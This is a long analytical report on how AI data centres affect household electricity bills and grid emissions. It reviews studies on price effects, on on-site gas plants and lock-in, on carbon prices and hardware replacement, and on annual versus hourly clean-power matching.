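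Studies of the past decade mostly describe the first situation. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the Brattle Group, a consultancy, compared US states in 2025. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* by Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) tried to isolate the effect of data centres. Models of future demand suggest the opposite. They include *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* by Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026) and *Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning* by Wan, Li and Kwon (2026).

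| Study | Design | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley Lab and Brattle | Regressions across US states, 2019–2024 | Real prices fell in the states with the fastest growth in demand |
| Watten and colleagues | Instrumental variables, US states, 2015–2024 | Residential price elasticity of −0.035 with respect to data-centre capacity |
| Zhou and colleagues | Simulation of Texas in 2030 with 38.9 GW of data centres | Residential cost rises by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour |
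| Wan and colleagues | Simulation of a small test grid with 500 MW of data centres | Average wholesale price rises by 45%, from $29.76 to $43.20 |

The Berkeley Lab and Brattle comparison can't establish cause, because companies may choose states where they expect electricity to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues looked for something that affects where data centres are built but doesn't directly affect electricity prices, and chose the length of highway planned in each state in the 1947 interstate plan. Data centres need fibre-optic cables, which tend to follow the highways. The method uses only the differences in data-centre capacity that highway length predicts, after allowing for population, economic output and region.

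An elasticity of −0.035 (uncertainty range −0.121 to −0.014) means that doubling data-centre capacity lowers residential prices by about 2.4%. The estimate for 2019 to 2024 alone is −0.017, or about 1.2% per doubling. A simpler regression that compares each state with itself over time gives −0.003, which is close to zero, so the larger estimates depend on the highway method. States with long highways for their population also tend to be large and thinly settled, which could affect electricity prices in other ways. The evidence that data centres didn't raise household bills over this period is more convincing than the evidence for the exact size of the reduction.

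The sample also ends in 2024, months before the first of PJM's high capacity prices took effect in June 2025. Watten and colleagues warn that supply constraints could reverse their result. Average residential prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025, after rising at roughly the same rate as inflation since 2019. Rivera Rivota and colleagues attribute the 2025 increase to several causes that vary by region, including grid repairs, extreme weather and fuel prices, so data centres alone can't explain it.

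Zhou and colleagues estimated how 371 announced Texas projects would affect household bills. They used a model to select new plants and lines, calculated wholesale prices at 182 points on the grid, and then estimated how much more reinforcement the network would need to withstand the failure of any single line. With 2023 weather, the average wholesale price rises from $26.43 to $37.67 per megawatt-hour. Household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, of which 1.12 cents (68%) comes from wholesale prices and 0.52 cents from transmission charges. A household that uses 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $16.40 more each month.

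The total ranges from 1.28 to 2.26 cents across five years of weather data. It falls to 0.92 cents if developers can put gas plants beside the data centres, mostly because wholesale prices rise less. The first data centres have the largest effect. With only a quarter of the announced projects, the wholesale part of the increase is 0.67 cents, or 60% of the full amount. Many announced projects may never open, so this case deserves as much attention as the estimate that includes them all.

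The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. These figures cover only May to October, come from a model with perfect foresight, and leave out prices above the market's $5,000 limit. When Zhou and colleagues modelled the Texas rules for pricing scarce reserves, the wholesale part more than doubled in most weather years, to between 2.3 and 2.9 cents, though it fell to 0.81 cents for 2023.

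In a region with spare capacity in its power plants and power lines, a new data centre will probably lower other customers' bills slightly. PJM no longer has that spare capacity, and Texas won't either if a large part of the announced demand arrives before new supply.

### If the plants come and the data centres don't

Forecasts of electricity demand have changed too fast to be reliable. In 2021 American utilities expected to need 24 GW over the following five years to meet growth in peak demand. By 2024 they expected to need 166 GW, about 90 GW of it for data centres. If that demand doesn't materialise, some of the plants built to meet it won't earn back what they cost.

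If a power plant is built for demand that never arrives, its owner takes the loss in a competitive market, and customers benefit from the surplus. Under regulation, customers usually pay for the plant if the commission judged it reasonable when the utility proposed it. Suppose a utility spends $2 billion on plants and lines for one data centre and recovers $200 million a year. If the data centre never opens and the other customers use 10 TWh a year, their price rises by 2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

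In a capacity market, a forecast that overestimates demand costs customers money even if nobody builds anything. PJM uses forecast demand to set how much capacity it buys, and it pays the same price for each megawatt. A forecast error that raised the price by $50 per megawatt-day would add about $2.5 billion to the value of a year's capacity.

Special tariffs for large loads shift some of the risk back to data centres. Watten and colleagues report that states including Kansas, Michigan and Delaware have pursued commitments such as minimum bills and long-term contracts. A minimum bill of 80% would make the data centre in the example pay $160 million a year even if it used no electricity, leaving other customers to pay the remaining $40 million.

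The length of the contract matters just as much. If it lasts 12 years and the equipment lasts 30, about $1.2 billion of the original cost remains unpaid when the data centre can leave. A minimum bill is also worth little if the customer is a project company that goes bankrupt, unless the utility holds collateral or a guarantee from a financially stronger firm. Having to provide either gives a developer less reason to request power for sites it may never build, so strict terms should improve demand forecasts as well as protect other customers.

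Tariffs have much less effect on wholesale prices. In the Texas simulation, data centres already pay about $0.8 billion of the $2.7 billion annual cost of new transmission. Household costs would increase by 1.87 cents instead of 1.64 if data centres paid none of it, but even if they paid all of it, households would still face the 1.12 cents that comes from wholesale prices. Only more supply, or data centres that use less electricity when supply is tight, would reduce the wholesale increase. In March 2026 seven technology companies signed a White House pledge to protect ratepayers, and whether it helps will depend on which of these costs it covers.

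### Sign, size and delay of the link

More data-centre demand raises wholesale prices and encourages investment in power plants. It slightly lowers household bills when there is spare capacity and raises them when capacity is short.

In the *AI for AI* equation, a 1% rise in total demand raises the wholesale price by about 1.4% if supply stays the same. In the Texas simulation, where the model can add power plants and transmission lines, the price rises by about 0.7%. Both are close to the 1% assumed in the earlier price-loop example. Using 1.4% instead changes that loop's gain from −0.02 to about −0.03, so higher electricity prices still barely slow AI investment. Other customers, who are less able to pay, make most of the adjustment.

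Supply has responded weakly so far. New plants and upgrades in PJM's auctions matched about half of the growth in forecast peak demand for 2026/27 and a quarter of it for 2028/29. Contracts of ten years or more could strengthen this response, because they provide a reliable income to lend against.

Wholesale prices change as soon as a data centre starts drawing power, and capacity prices can change about two years earlier, when its demand enters the forecast. Solar farms and batteries can follow within a year or two if they have permits and a grid connection. A gas plant would open between about 2031 and 2033 if its owner ordered the turbine today.

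## On-site gas plants and long-term dependence on fossil fuel

A developer who can't wait for a grid connection can build a power plant beside the data centre. More than 80% of the on-site generation that North American developers have announced would run on natural gas, according to S&P Global, a market-data company. Most of these plants emit more per kilowatt-hour than the grid, and their owners may keep running them long after a grid connection becomes available.

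### Why developers build their own plants

*Bypassing the Grid*, by Thomas, who runs the power-project tracking company Cleanview, reports that a grid connection in northern Virginia can take seven years. In Memphis, the AI company xAI brought in mobile gas generators and powered up the first part of its Colossus data centre about four months after site work began. A year's delay can cost more than a decade of electricity bills, so developers will accept expensive power if it arrives early.

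On-site power is expensive largely because it needs spare equipment. According to the IEA, a gas turbine is available 85% to 95% of the year, while data centres typically aim for at least 99.999%. The IEA estimates that developers must therefore install 30% to 70% more capacity than the data centre needs.

Suppose a 1 GW site uses 50 MW turbines, each of which works 95% of the time and fails independently of the others. With exactly 20 turbines, at least one is out of service 64% of the time. With 27 turbines, or 1.35 GW, available capacity falls below 1 GW for only about 20 minutes a year, although a broken gas pipeline would still stop all the turbines at once.

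The IEA estimates that on-site electricity costs $180 to $220 per megawatt-hour if turbines are available only 85% of the time. Large industrial customers in Texas and Louisiana can pay as little as $60 per megawatt-hour for grid power. The IEA doubts that on-site plants are always a faster way to get power, because turbines take a long time to deliver and the plants need permits.

### Plant types and emissions

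Burning natural gas releases roughly 200 grams of CO2 per kilowatt-hour of heat, so a plant's carbon intensity depends on how much of that heat it turns into electricity:

carbon intensity = 200 ÷ efficiency

A simple-cycle gas turbine with an efficiency of 40% emits about 500 g of CO2 per kWh. A combined-cycle plant, which uses the hot exhaust to drive a second turbine, emits about 360 g per kWh at 55% efficiency. But some buyers must wait until the early 2030s for the largest combined-cycle turbines, and only one of the projects Thomas reviewed would use heavy-duty turbines.

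Developers are buying smaller machines instead. Many are simple-cycle turbines derived from jet engines, and one supplier rebuilds old Boeing 747 engines. Others are reciprocating engines, which use pistons like a car engine, or fuel cells, which produce electricity from gas without burning it. Small units also make spares cheaper to keep.

Hausfather (2026) compared these options in *Off-grid data centers have 60-80% higher emissions*. The figures include leaks of methane, the main component of natural gas and a powerful greenhouse gas.

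| Plant type | Share of planned on-site capacity | Emissions (g CO2 equivalent per kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple-cycle turbine | 46% | 705 |
| Reciprocating engine | 34% | 740 |
| Fuel cell | 14% | 7–10% above the US grid average |
| Combined cycle | About 0% | 7–10% above the US grid average |

The shares are rough, because developers have identified the equipment for only about 30% of planned capacity. Simple-cycle turbines and engines emit 63% to 80% more than average grid power in Texas, PJM or the United States as a whole. Counting only CO2, they emit 31% to 63% more. Engines emit the most, partly because almost 3% of their gas escapes unburnt.

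Hausfather also compared on-site plants with the local grid in seven areas where developers are building data centres. In six of them, turbines and engines emitted 36% to 95% more than the grid. In the seventh, Cheyenne, Wyoming, where coal supplies nearly 60% of grid electricity, emissions were about equal.

### How much on-site gas to expect

Planned gas capacity at data centers is growing very quickly. In March 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Plan to Boost On-Site Gas Power 57-Fold, BNEF Says* (2026) reported that the energy research firm BloombergNEF had counted 114 GW worldwide. By November the firm's count had reached 181 GW, including 165 GW in the United States, according to EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026). Forecasts of how much developers will build are much lower.

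The IEA expects 15 to 27 GW of on-site gas plants by 2030, mostly in the United States. After allowing for spare capacity, they could serve 9 to 20 GW of data-centre demand. S&P Global expects on-site plants to serve 22 to 32 GW in the same period. BloombergNEF's *Six Things to Know About BNEF's New US Data Center Capacity Outlook* (2026) estimates that developers will need 48 GW of on-site gas by 2035 to meet the firm's demand forecast if the US grid never connects more than 10 GW of new data centres a year, its highest annual total so far.

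BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026) estimates that the US plants would emit 345 million tonnes of CO2 a year if developers built them all. That is 23% of the 1,485 million tonnes that the US power sector emitted in 2025, according to *Data center gas plants to boost U.S. power emissions by 20%* (Day and Chediak, 2026). BloombergNEF puts the increase in the sector's emissions at 10%. The two figures would be consistent if the 10% excludes emissions the grid would have produced to supply the same electricity.

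The IEA's range implies far lower emissions. At 70% of full demand and 500 g/kWh, 9 to 20 GW of data centres would cause 28 to 61 million tonnes a year, or about 2% to 4% of US power-sector emissions in 2025.

### Emissions from AI data centres to 2030

On-site plants also affect the emissions of AI data centres as a group. Xie, Bistline and colleagues (2026), in *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization*, used public records to work out which data centres serve AI, how much electricity they use and where it comes from. They then added documented expansion plans up to 2030. The table shows their Current Policies scenario, with carbon intensity calculated from the other two rows.

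| | 2024 | 2030 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity (TWh) | 57.2 | About 250 | × 4.4 |
| Carbon intensity (g/kWh) | 357 | 275 | −23% |
| Emissions (million tonnes) | 20.4 | 68.7 | × 3.4 |

Electricity demand grows by a factor of 4.4 and carbon intensity falls to 0.77 times its 2024 level, so emissions, which are the product of the two, grow by a factor of 3.4. If carbon intensity stayed at its 2024 level, emissions would reach 89 million tonnes, so cleaner electricity avoids about 20 million tonnes. To hold emissions at 20.4 million tonnes despite the growth in demand, carbon intensity would have to fall by 77%, to 82 g/kWh.

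The United States accounts for 73% of the 2030 emissions. If countries meet their national climate pledges, the world total falls to 53.6 million tonnes. On a path to net-zero emissions by 2050, it falls to 48.3 million, which is still 2.4 times the 2024 figure.

For a site with its own plant, Xie and colleagues blended two emission factors:

site's carbon intensity = (1 − b) × grid intensity + b × on-site intensity

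Here b is the share of the site's electricity that comes from the on-site plant. This formula applied only if records showed that the plant supplies the site's routine demand. Sites with backup generators or power purchase agreements kept the grid factor.

Suppose a data centre gets half its electricity from the grid, at a carbon intensity of 300 g/kWh, and half from its own gas plant, at 600 g/kWh. Its average intensity is 450 g/kWh. If the grid's intensity falls by a third, to 200 g/kWh, the average falls by only 11%, to 400 g/kWh. A cleaner grid lowers the average less when the on-site plant supplies a larger share of the electricity.

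This effect is strongest in Texas, where AI data centres' electricity use grows from 5.8 to 50.8 TWh in the projection. At today's grid intensity, they would emit about 17 million tonnes in 2030. The projected 42% fall in the Texas grid's carbon intensity would cut that to 10 million, but on-site plants supply about half of the new capacity and bring emissions back up to 16 million.

Xie and colleagues used the same data centres, electricity use and on-site plants in every scenario and varied only the grid's carbon intensity, which was also set in advance. The projection therefore calculates emissions from computing growth without any feedback. New AI load can't make the grid dirtier or lead to new wind farms, and a change in emissions can't affect how many data centres companies build. The projection also never lets a site switch from its own plant to the grid, so it assumes continued gas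 use up to 2030 and can't serve as evidence for it.

The published range for 2030, 60.8 to 73.9 million tonnes, covers uncertainty about the data centres' construction, efficiency and use, but not about emission factors or which sites serve AI. The total may well be too low, because the IEA expects AI-focused data centres to use around 465 TWh in 2030, nearly twice the study's estimate. Xie and colleagues also exclude methane leaks from gas supply.

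### The lock-in argument

Lock-in is the continued use of a technology because money has already gone into it, even when a better one is available. BloombergNEF warns that on-site gas could have this effect. The argument needs four premises:

1. Developers will build the plants.
2. The plants will be the data centres' main source of electricity.
3. Owners will keep running them once a grid connection arrives.
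4. Cleaner electricity would otherwise have supplied the data centres.

Equipment orders are the best evidence that developers will build. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, count 75 GW of firm orders, nearly three times the top of the IEA's range for 2030. They work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this market and was early to predict its growth. Construction is far behind orders. In satellite images of US projects, the IEA found that only about a fifth had started clearing land or building by February 2026. Thomas counted roughly 2 GW in operation by mid-2026, out of about 90 GW planned, and 60% of the planned capacity had no permit yet.

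Many of the remaining projects will probably fail, but tens of gigawatts are still likely to be built. Axios quotes Thomas as saying that only about 30% of proposed US gas plants have historically reached operation. At that rate, about 50 GW of BloombergNEF's 165 GW would do so. New Mexico has blocked a pipeline for a 2.45 GW plant that would serve OpenAI and Oracle, and the governor of Texas has announced a pause in data-centre approvals.

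Some on-site gas plants are already a data centre's main power supply. Cleanview's *Data Center Developers Want to Build Their Own Power Plants* describes a Virginia data centre that has drawn all its power from eight on-site turbines since September 2025. But installed capacity overstates how much electricity such plants will produce, because part of it is spare. If a data centre averages 70% of its maximum demand and its plant has 30% to 70% more capacity than that maximum, the turbines average 41% to 54% of full output. The 60% that Day and Chediak assumed in their main estimate is therefore probably too high for such plants.

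### What happens when the grid connection arrives

The argument that on-site gas plants cause lock-in depends most on whether owners keep running them once they can use grid power instead. Before construction, a developer compares the full cost of on-site power with the price of grid power, and the grid is usually cheaper. Once the plant is paid for, only its running costs matter. At the IEA's gas price of $4 per million British thermal units and an efficiency of 40%, fuel costs $34 per megawatt-hour. Even if grid power cost only $60 per megawatt-hour, the owner of a 1 GW data centre running at 70% would save about $160 million a year by burning gas, before maintenance. The grid would become cheaper only if gas rose above about $7 per million British thermal units.

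The way utilities charge for grid power can reverse this result. AEP Ohio requires data centres to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request for 12 years. Suppose $40 of the $60 grid price is owed whether or not the data centre uses the power. Burning gas then avoids only $20 in grid charges but costs $34, so the owner has a reason to switch to grid power. A minimum bill designed to protect other customers could therefore also reduce lock-in.

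A shortage of electricity would have the opposite effect, because a company with more chips than it can power will use the grid connection to run more of them and keep its gas plant running too. The Memphis project shows both possibilities. The IEA reports that xAI scaled back the turbines at its first site when a 150 MW grid connection opened. But xAI has since added dozens of turbines nearby, and by mid-2026 its two sites had about 1.5 GW in operation.

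Contracts also influence the choice. In Bowling Green, Ohio, Meta has a ten-year agreement for power from a 350 MW gas plant, although the site is within a few hundred feet of a large substation. At Meta's data centre in El Paso, the gas plant will operate disconnected from the grid for five years, after which the local utility may connect it to its own system. The plant could then keep burning gas for other customers. Developers announced nearly all these projects after the start of 2025, so there are still very few examples of what owners do once they can connect to the grid.

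### What would have supplied the load otherwise

The comparison with average grid power supports the premise that on-site gas displaces cleaner electricity. Clean supply is also growing, and BloombergNEF's *US Clean Power Rises With Data Centers* (2026) forecasts record US additions, driven partly by data centres and tax credits. A gas plant on the grid can cut its output when wind and solar are plentiful, but an isolated data centre has to run its gas plant at all hours unless it has another source of power.

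The emissions from new load depend on the plants that respond to it, which can be dirty, so average carbon intensity is the wrong measure for decisions about that load. Spotlight PA (2026) reports that US coal generation rose by 13% in 2025, partly because of data centres, and that power-sector emissions rose by 4%. S&P Global expects utilities to add 55 to 65 GW of gas plants to the grid between 2025 and 2030. It also counts over 37 GW of coal plants whose owners have delayed closing them or plan to convert them to gas.

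A 1 GW data centre that averages 70% of full power uses 6.1 TWh of electricity a year. If on-site gas turbines supply it at 500 g of CO2 per kWh, they emit 3.1 million tonnes of CO2 a year.

| Supply from the grid instead | Intensity (g/kWh) | Emissions (million tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly new wind and solar, some gas | 150 | 0.9 |
| New combined-cycle gas plant | 360 | 2.2 |
| Coal plant that closes later than planned | 900 | 5.5 |

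On-site gas is worse than the first two options and better than the third, so connecting to a grid with spare coal capacity could increase emissions in the short run. Over 15 or 20 years the grid is likely to be cleaner in most places, since few companies are building coal plants in the United States and the existing ones are old.

For some projects, the alternative to building an on-site gas plant is to wait several years. All the plant's emissions in those years are additional, unless the company would have built the data centre elsewhere.

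### Bridges, backup and other customers' bills

Many developers describe their gas plants as a bridge until the grid connection is ready. At OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, about 1 GW of gas turbines could later serve as backup. They would then run for few hours a year, replacing the diesel generators that data centres normally keep for emergencies.

Switching from on-site gas to grid power can greatly reduce a data centre's emissions if the grid supplies clean electricity. Over 20 years, the 1 GW data centre in the example would emit 61 million tonnes if it used its own turbines throughout. If it switched after five years to grid power at 150 g/kWh, it would emit 29 million tonnes. If new combined-cycle gas plants supplied the grid power instead, the total would be 48 million tonnes.

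According to Argus Media, developers also say that their own plants keep them from competing with households for grid power. The Texas simulation described earlier supports this claim, because household costs rose less when developers could put gas plants beside their data centres. However, Rissman and Gimon (2026) argue in *Behind-the-meter data center gas plants will raise US energy bills* that the extra demand for gas raises prices for everyone. If gas prices rise by $1 per million British thermal units (Btu), a grid plant that burns seven million Btu per megawatt-hour must charge $7 more per megawatt-hour, and gas plants often set the wholesale price. On-site plants can therefore spare other customers the cost of new power lines but still raise their energy costs.

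Faster grid connections would reduce the need for on-site gas plants as a stopgap. Cohen, Sylla and Choudhary (2026) argue in *The Case for Grid-Connected Data Centers* that grid power is cleaner and cheaper than on-site power, and that connections can be fast enough. BloombergNEF found that most policies for speeding up connections are too new to judge, but that requiring financial commitments does remove speculative requests. The Ohio tariff, for example, cut the utility's list of proposed projects from over 30 GW to 13 GW.

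On-site gas also weakens the shortage loop, because it lets investment go ahead where the grid has no spare power. In the earlier illustration, if on-site gas halved that loop's gain from −0.5 to −0.25, an initial 1% rise in investment would grow to 1.18% instead of shrinking to 0.91%. Emissions would then rise both because companies would build more compute and because they would run some of it on dirtier electricity.

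## How carbon intensity acts back on AI investment

AI investment affects the carbon intensity of electricity, but the two form a feedback loop only if carbon intensity also affects how much companies invest. Carbon prices, companies' climate targets, their lenders and shareholders, and local opposition could all create this link.

### What a carbon price adds to the cost of AI

Under a carbon price, power plants pay for each tonne of CO2 they emit. At $50 a tonne, a plant that emits 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour (400 g/kWh) pays an extra $20 for every megawatt-hour it generates. If the plant passes on the whole charge, a data centre that draws 1 GW all year pays about $175 million more. That is 2% of the site's total annual cost of roughly $8.7 billion.

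Most real carbon prices are lower. *CEO-DC* (Rodríguez Álvarez, Constantinescu and colleagues, 2025) gives a world average of $32 a tonne and a high of $167, in Uruguay.

| Carbon price ($ per tonne) | Added electricity cost ($ per MWh) | Added cost for 1 GW ($ million a year) | Share of total annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 13 | 112 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 20 | 175 | 2.0% |
| 167 | 67 | 585 | 6.7% |
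| 745 | 298 | 2,610 | 30% |

A carbon price of $745 a tonne would raise the cost of computing by 30%, about as much as chip rents rose in early 2026 while use kept growing. No plausible carbon price would therefore do much to limit the scale of AI.

Carbon prices matter a little more for the choice of site. Suppose the plants that set the electricity price emit 0.1 tonnes per megawatt-hour on one grid and 0.8 on another. At $50 a tonne, powering a 1 GW site costs $307 million a year more on the dirtier grid, or $1.5 billion more over five years. But a year's delay in getting power can cost $8.6 billion, so the dirtier grid is still the better choice if it can connect the site about nine weeks sooner. If only one region charges for carbon, some companies may build outside it, which lowers the region's emissions more than the world's.

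A carbon price has much more influence on power plants, because fuel and emissions make up most of their running costs. In the earlier example, moving a computing job to the early morning replaced a gas turbine with a cheaper coal plant. A carbon price of about $56 a tonne would make the gas turbine cheaper. In the Mid-Atlantic simulation of flexible data centres, $10 a tonne was enough to turn a rise in emissions into a fall. A carbon price can therefore cut AI's emissions considerably while barely changing AI investment.

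### When it pays to replace old hardware

Newer chips do the same work with less electricity, so a carbon price could also persuade companies to replace old ones sooner. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues, at the Swiss university EPFL, calculated how high it would have to be. Replacement pays for itself if the new hardware costs less than the electricity it saves. Otherwise, a carbon price has to make up the difference:

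carbon price needed = (cost of new hardware − saving on electricity) ÷ emissions avoided

Suppose old servers use 100 MWh a year, and new ones costing $50,000 do the same work with 25 MWh. Over five years the new servers save 375 MWh. At $150 per MWh, that is worth $56,250, so replacement pays. At $80 per MWh, it is worth only $30,000, which is $20,000 less than the servers cost. On a grid that emits 400 g of CO2 per kWh, the new servers also avoid 150 tonnes of CO2, ignoring emissions from making them, so a carbon price of about $133 a tonne would cover the shortfall.

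The team used results from MLPerf, a standard set of AI speed and energy tests, for chips released between 2018 and 2024. With electricity at $150 per megawatt-hour and a carbon intensity of 400 g/kWh, replacing hardware every six years paid for itself on average. To pay for itself, a five-year cycle would need an extra carbon charge of $87 a tonne ($35 per megawatt-hour), and a four-year cycle would need $512 a tonne ($205 per megawatt-hour). The charge needed varied widely between chips. For one language model in Virginia, replacing Nvidia's 2018 V100 with its 2024 B200 needed no carbon charge, while replacing the 2020 A100 with the B200 needed about $2,100 a tonne.

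These carbon prices are probably too low for large AI companies, because many of them pay less for electricity. At $80 per megawatt-hour, a five-year cycle would need a carbon price of about $260 a tonne instead of $87.

The replacement test also assumes a fixed amount of work, but AI companies usually replace chips to do more. A company that is short of power may replace old chips early even without a carbon price, but it will use the electricity it saves for extra computing, so its emissions won't fall. Rodríguez Álvarez and colleagues acknowledge this growth. In their trends, computing capacity grows by 60% a year and energy efficiency improves by 43%, so electricity use rises by 12% a year. Carbon intensity would have to fall by about 11% a year to keep operating emissions level.

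### Climate targets, investors and local opposition

Companies' own climate targets may also lead them to respond to carbon intensity. Amazon now aims to cut the carbon intensity of its electricity by 65% between 2019 and 2030, according to bdnews24.com's *COP31 AI pledge draws little support from US tech giants* (2026). Such a target doesn't limit growth in electricity use. If Amazon's use tripled over those years, it could meet the target and still emit 5% more from electricity (3 × 0.35 = 1.05).

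Amazon also aims for net-zero emissions by 2040, which would limit its total emissions. Holder (2026), in *How Amazon matched its global energy use with clean power*, reported that these rose even though the company bought as much clean power as it used. Electricity may not explain all of the rise, since Amazon also runs a delivery business and constructs many buildings. Carbon Direct's *AI scale and climate commitments* estimates that construction and equipment can account for 40% of a data centre's lifetime emissions if its electricity is very clean. Amazon still raised its spending forecast during 2026 despite the rise in emissions.

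Investors could have a larger effect than carbon prices if they acted on emissions. One extra percentage point of interest on a 1 GW site costs $440 million a year, as much as a carbon price of $126 a tonne. Some Amazon shareholders are concerned about data centres' environmental impact and the opposition to them, but the company still plans to spend more in 2027. Interest rates on the loans for Anthropic's data centres depended on guarantees and repayment order, with no visible discount for clean power.

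Local opposition has done more to stop projects. The IEA cited a count by Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks such opposition, of 20 blocked or delayed American projects worth $98 billion. This count is the best evidence that any of these pressures affects investment. But residents also object to higher bills, noise and water use, and a data centre that runs on clean power can cause all three. If opposition stopped 10% of planned investment, concern about emissions accounted for a quarter of that, and half of the stopped projects moved elsewhere, emissions concerns would reduce investment by 1.25%. If that loss grew in proportion to carbon intensity, a 10% increase in carbon intensity would reduce investment by only about another 0.13%.

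Local opposition can make AI's electricity dirtier. A developer who wants to reassure residents about their electricity bills may build an on-site gas plant, which usually emits more carbon per unit of electricity than the local grid.

### Whether AI demand speeds up clean energy

Some also argue that AI's growth will make electricity cleaner. AI companies buy clean power, which leads developers to build new plants. Those plants displace fossil fuels, and the early orders make new technologies cheaper for other buyers. This argument depends on every step being true.

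Technology companies signed around 40% of corporate renewable contracts in 2025, and they are also buying from sources that can run at any hour. Carbon Direct lists investments in nuclear, geothermal and long-duration storage, as well as a Google agreement for 400 MW from a gas plant with carbon capture that is due to open in 2029.

A purchase is additional if it leads to a new plant that would not have existed without the buyer. A power purchase agreement can do this because it gives the plant's owner a steady income to borrow against. Suppose the agreed price is $50 per megawatt-hour. If the market price is $35, the buyer pays the owner the missing $15, and if it is $60, the owner pays the buyer the extra $10. A renewable energy certificate is a much weaker incentive. It records that a plant generated one megawatt-hour of renewable electricity, and the owner can sell it separately from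 the power. If a plant earns $40 per megawatt-hour from its power, an extra $2 from certificates rarely determines whether anyone builds it.

Nuclear deals vary in the same way. In 2025 Meta agreed to buy the output of the Clinton reactor in Illinois, which was already running. Google's deal that year supports reopening the Duane Arnold reactor in Iowa, which its owner expects to restart around 2029. Reopening a reactor adds clean power, but buying from an existing one does so only if it would otherwise have closed.

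New clean plants must also displace enough fossil generation to offset the emissions from AI's demand. Suppose a company's data centres use 10 TWh a year, and the power plants that increase output to supply them emit 500 g of CO2 per kWh. This adds 5 million tonnes of CO2. The company buys 10 TWh from new wind farms. If developers would have built half of them anyway, and the other half displace generation that emits 400 g/kWh, the purchases avoid 2 million tonnes. The company can report zero emissions, but the net increase is 3 million tonnes.

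So far, clean power hasn't kept up with demand in the United States, where coal generation and power-sector emissions both rose in 2025, partly because of data centres. The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which the 400 largest American data centres caused more emissions than Denmark in a year that preceded most of the AI boom.

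How much AI companies' orders lower a technology's cost depends on how much of it has already been built. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time the world doubles the total capacity it has built. If 2,000 GW of solar already exists, another 50 GW lowers its cost by less than 1%. For a technology with only 1 GW in operation, another 3 GW would lower the cost by 36%. AI companies' orders could therefore greatly reduce the cost of small reactors or advanced geothermal plants, if these become cheaper with experience as solar panels did.

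Trellis' *What's next for the GHG Protocol's Scope 2 overhaul* reports that fewer businesses signed agreements for wind and solar power in 2026, partly because demand from data-centre companies had pushed up prices. If AI companies only outbid others for the same projects, their contracts add little clean power. The argument that these contracts add clean power is most convincing for new technologies that need a first customer, and it applies more to emissions in the 2030s than to emissions today.

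### Annual and hourly matching

Most companies that claim to use 100% renewable electricity match their total consumption over a year with renewable purchases. Hourly matching counts clean power only if a plant generates it in the same hour that the buyer uses electricity.

Suppose a data centre draws 100 MW all day, or 2,400 MWh, and buys the output of a solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours. The farm also generates 2,400 MWh, so it matches 100% of the data centre's consumption over the day. Hour by hour, it matches only the 800 MWh that the data centre uses while the sun shines, or 33%. The remaining 1,600 MWh comes from other plants.

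GHG Protocol, which writes widely used rules for reporting corporate emissions, has proposed stricter rules for purchased electricity. Companies currently report two totals for the emissions from this electricity, known as Scope 2 emissions. The location-based total uses the local grid's average carbon intensity, and the market-based total takes account of contracts and certificates. Under the proposal, certificates would count towards the market-based total only if they matched the hour of consumption and came from a plant that could deliver power to the buyer's grid. The law firm Linklaters points out that certificates could become scarce at night and in other hours with little renewable output.

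The proposal met strong opposition. GHG Protocol received nearly 1,100 responses from 56 countries, and Trellis reports that 22% of respondents, and only 12% of businesses, strongly favoured hourly matching. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) reports that 87% of opponents feared the rule would discourage companies from buying clean power, and 86% objected to the administrative burden. Of those who rated exemptions for smaller users, 76% supported them. GHG Protocol has also proposed protecting existing contracts and letting companies estimate their hourly use from standard patterns.

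GHG Protocol's standards board approved the proposals only for consultation, and GHG Protocol is now looking for a compromise. It scheduled a second consultation for 2026 and expects to publish the standard in 2027. The Science Based Targets initiative, which assesses companies' climate targets, has made hourly matching optional for now. The initiative will still require major electricity users to disclose how well their clean power matches their use in each hour, Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate ‘100% renewable’ tariffs*. Google already tracks its clean power with certificates that record the hour of generation, as Stauffer (2026) explains in *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*.

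### The theory behind *Certificates without Electrons?*

Golden, Balasubramanian and Balasubramanian (2026), in *Certificates without Electrons?*, studied what the difference in timing does to the grid. They define a "timing wedge" as the electricity a data centre uses in hours when its clean supply falls short:

timing wedge = (total use − total clean supply) + surplus clean supply

The surplus is clean power beyond what the data centre uses in the same hour. Annual matching makes the part in brackets zero, so the wedge equals the surplus. In the solar example, both are 1,600 MWh. A larger solar farm would increase the surplus much more than it reduced the wedge, because it still couldn't produce at night.

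Golden and colleagues compare three ways to buy clean power. On-site renewables with enough storage can reduce the wedge to almost zero. With a power purchase agreement, the wedge remains in the hours when the contracted plant produces too little. With certificates bought separately, the wedge is the whole load, because the model assumes that the certificates have no effect on what the grid delivers.

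The model also predicts how much new renewable capacity each option brings about. Investors demand a higher return if a plant's income is uncertain:

required return = basic return + price of risk × variability of income

With a basic return of 5% and a price of risk of 0.1, the required return is 6% when variability is 0.1 and 10% when it is 0.5. An on-site buyer who pays for availability removes most of the risk. A power purchase agreement fixes the price but leaves the owner exposed to the weather, and certificates remove hardly any risk. In the model, on-site deals therefore lead to the most new capacity and certificates to almost none. Golden and colleagues say they haven't tested this ranking.

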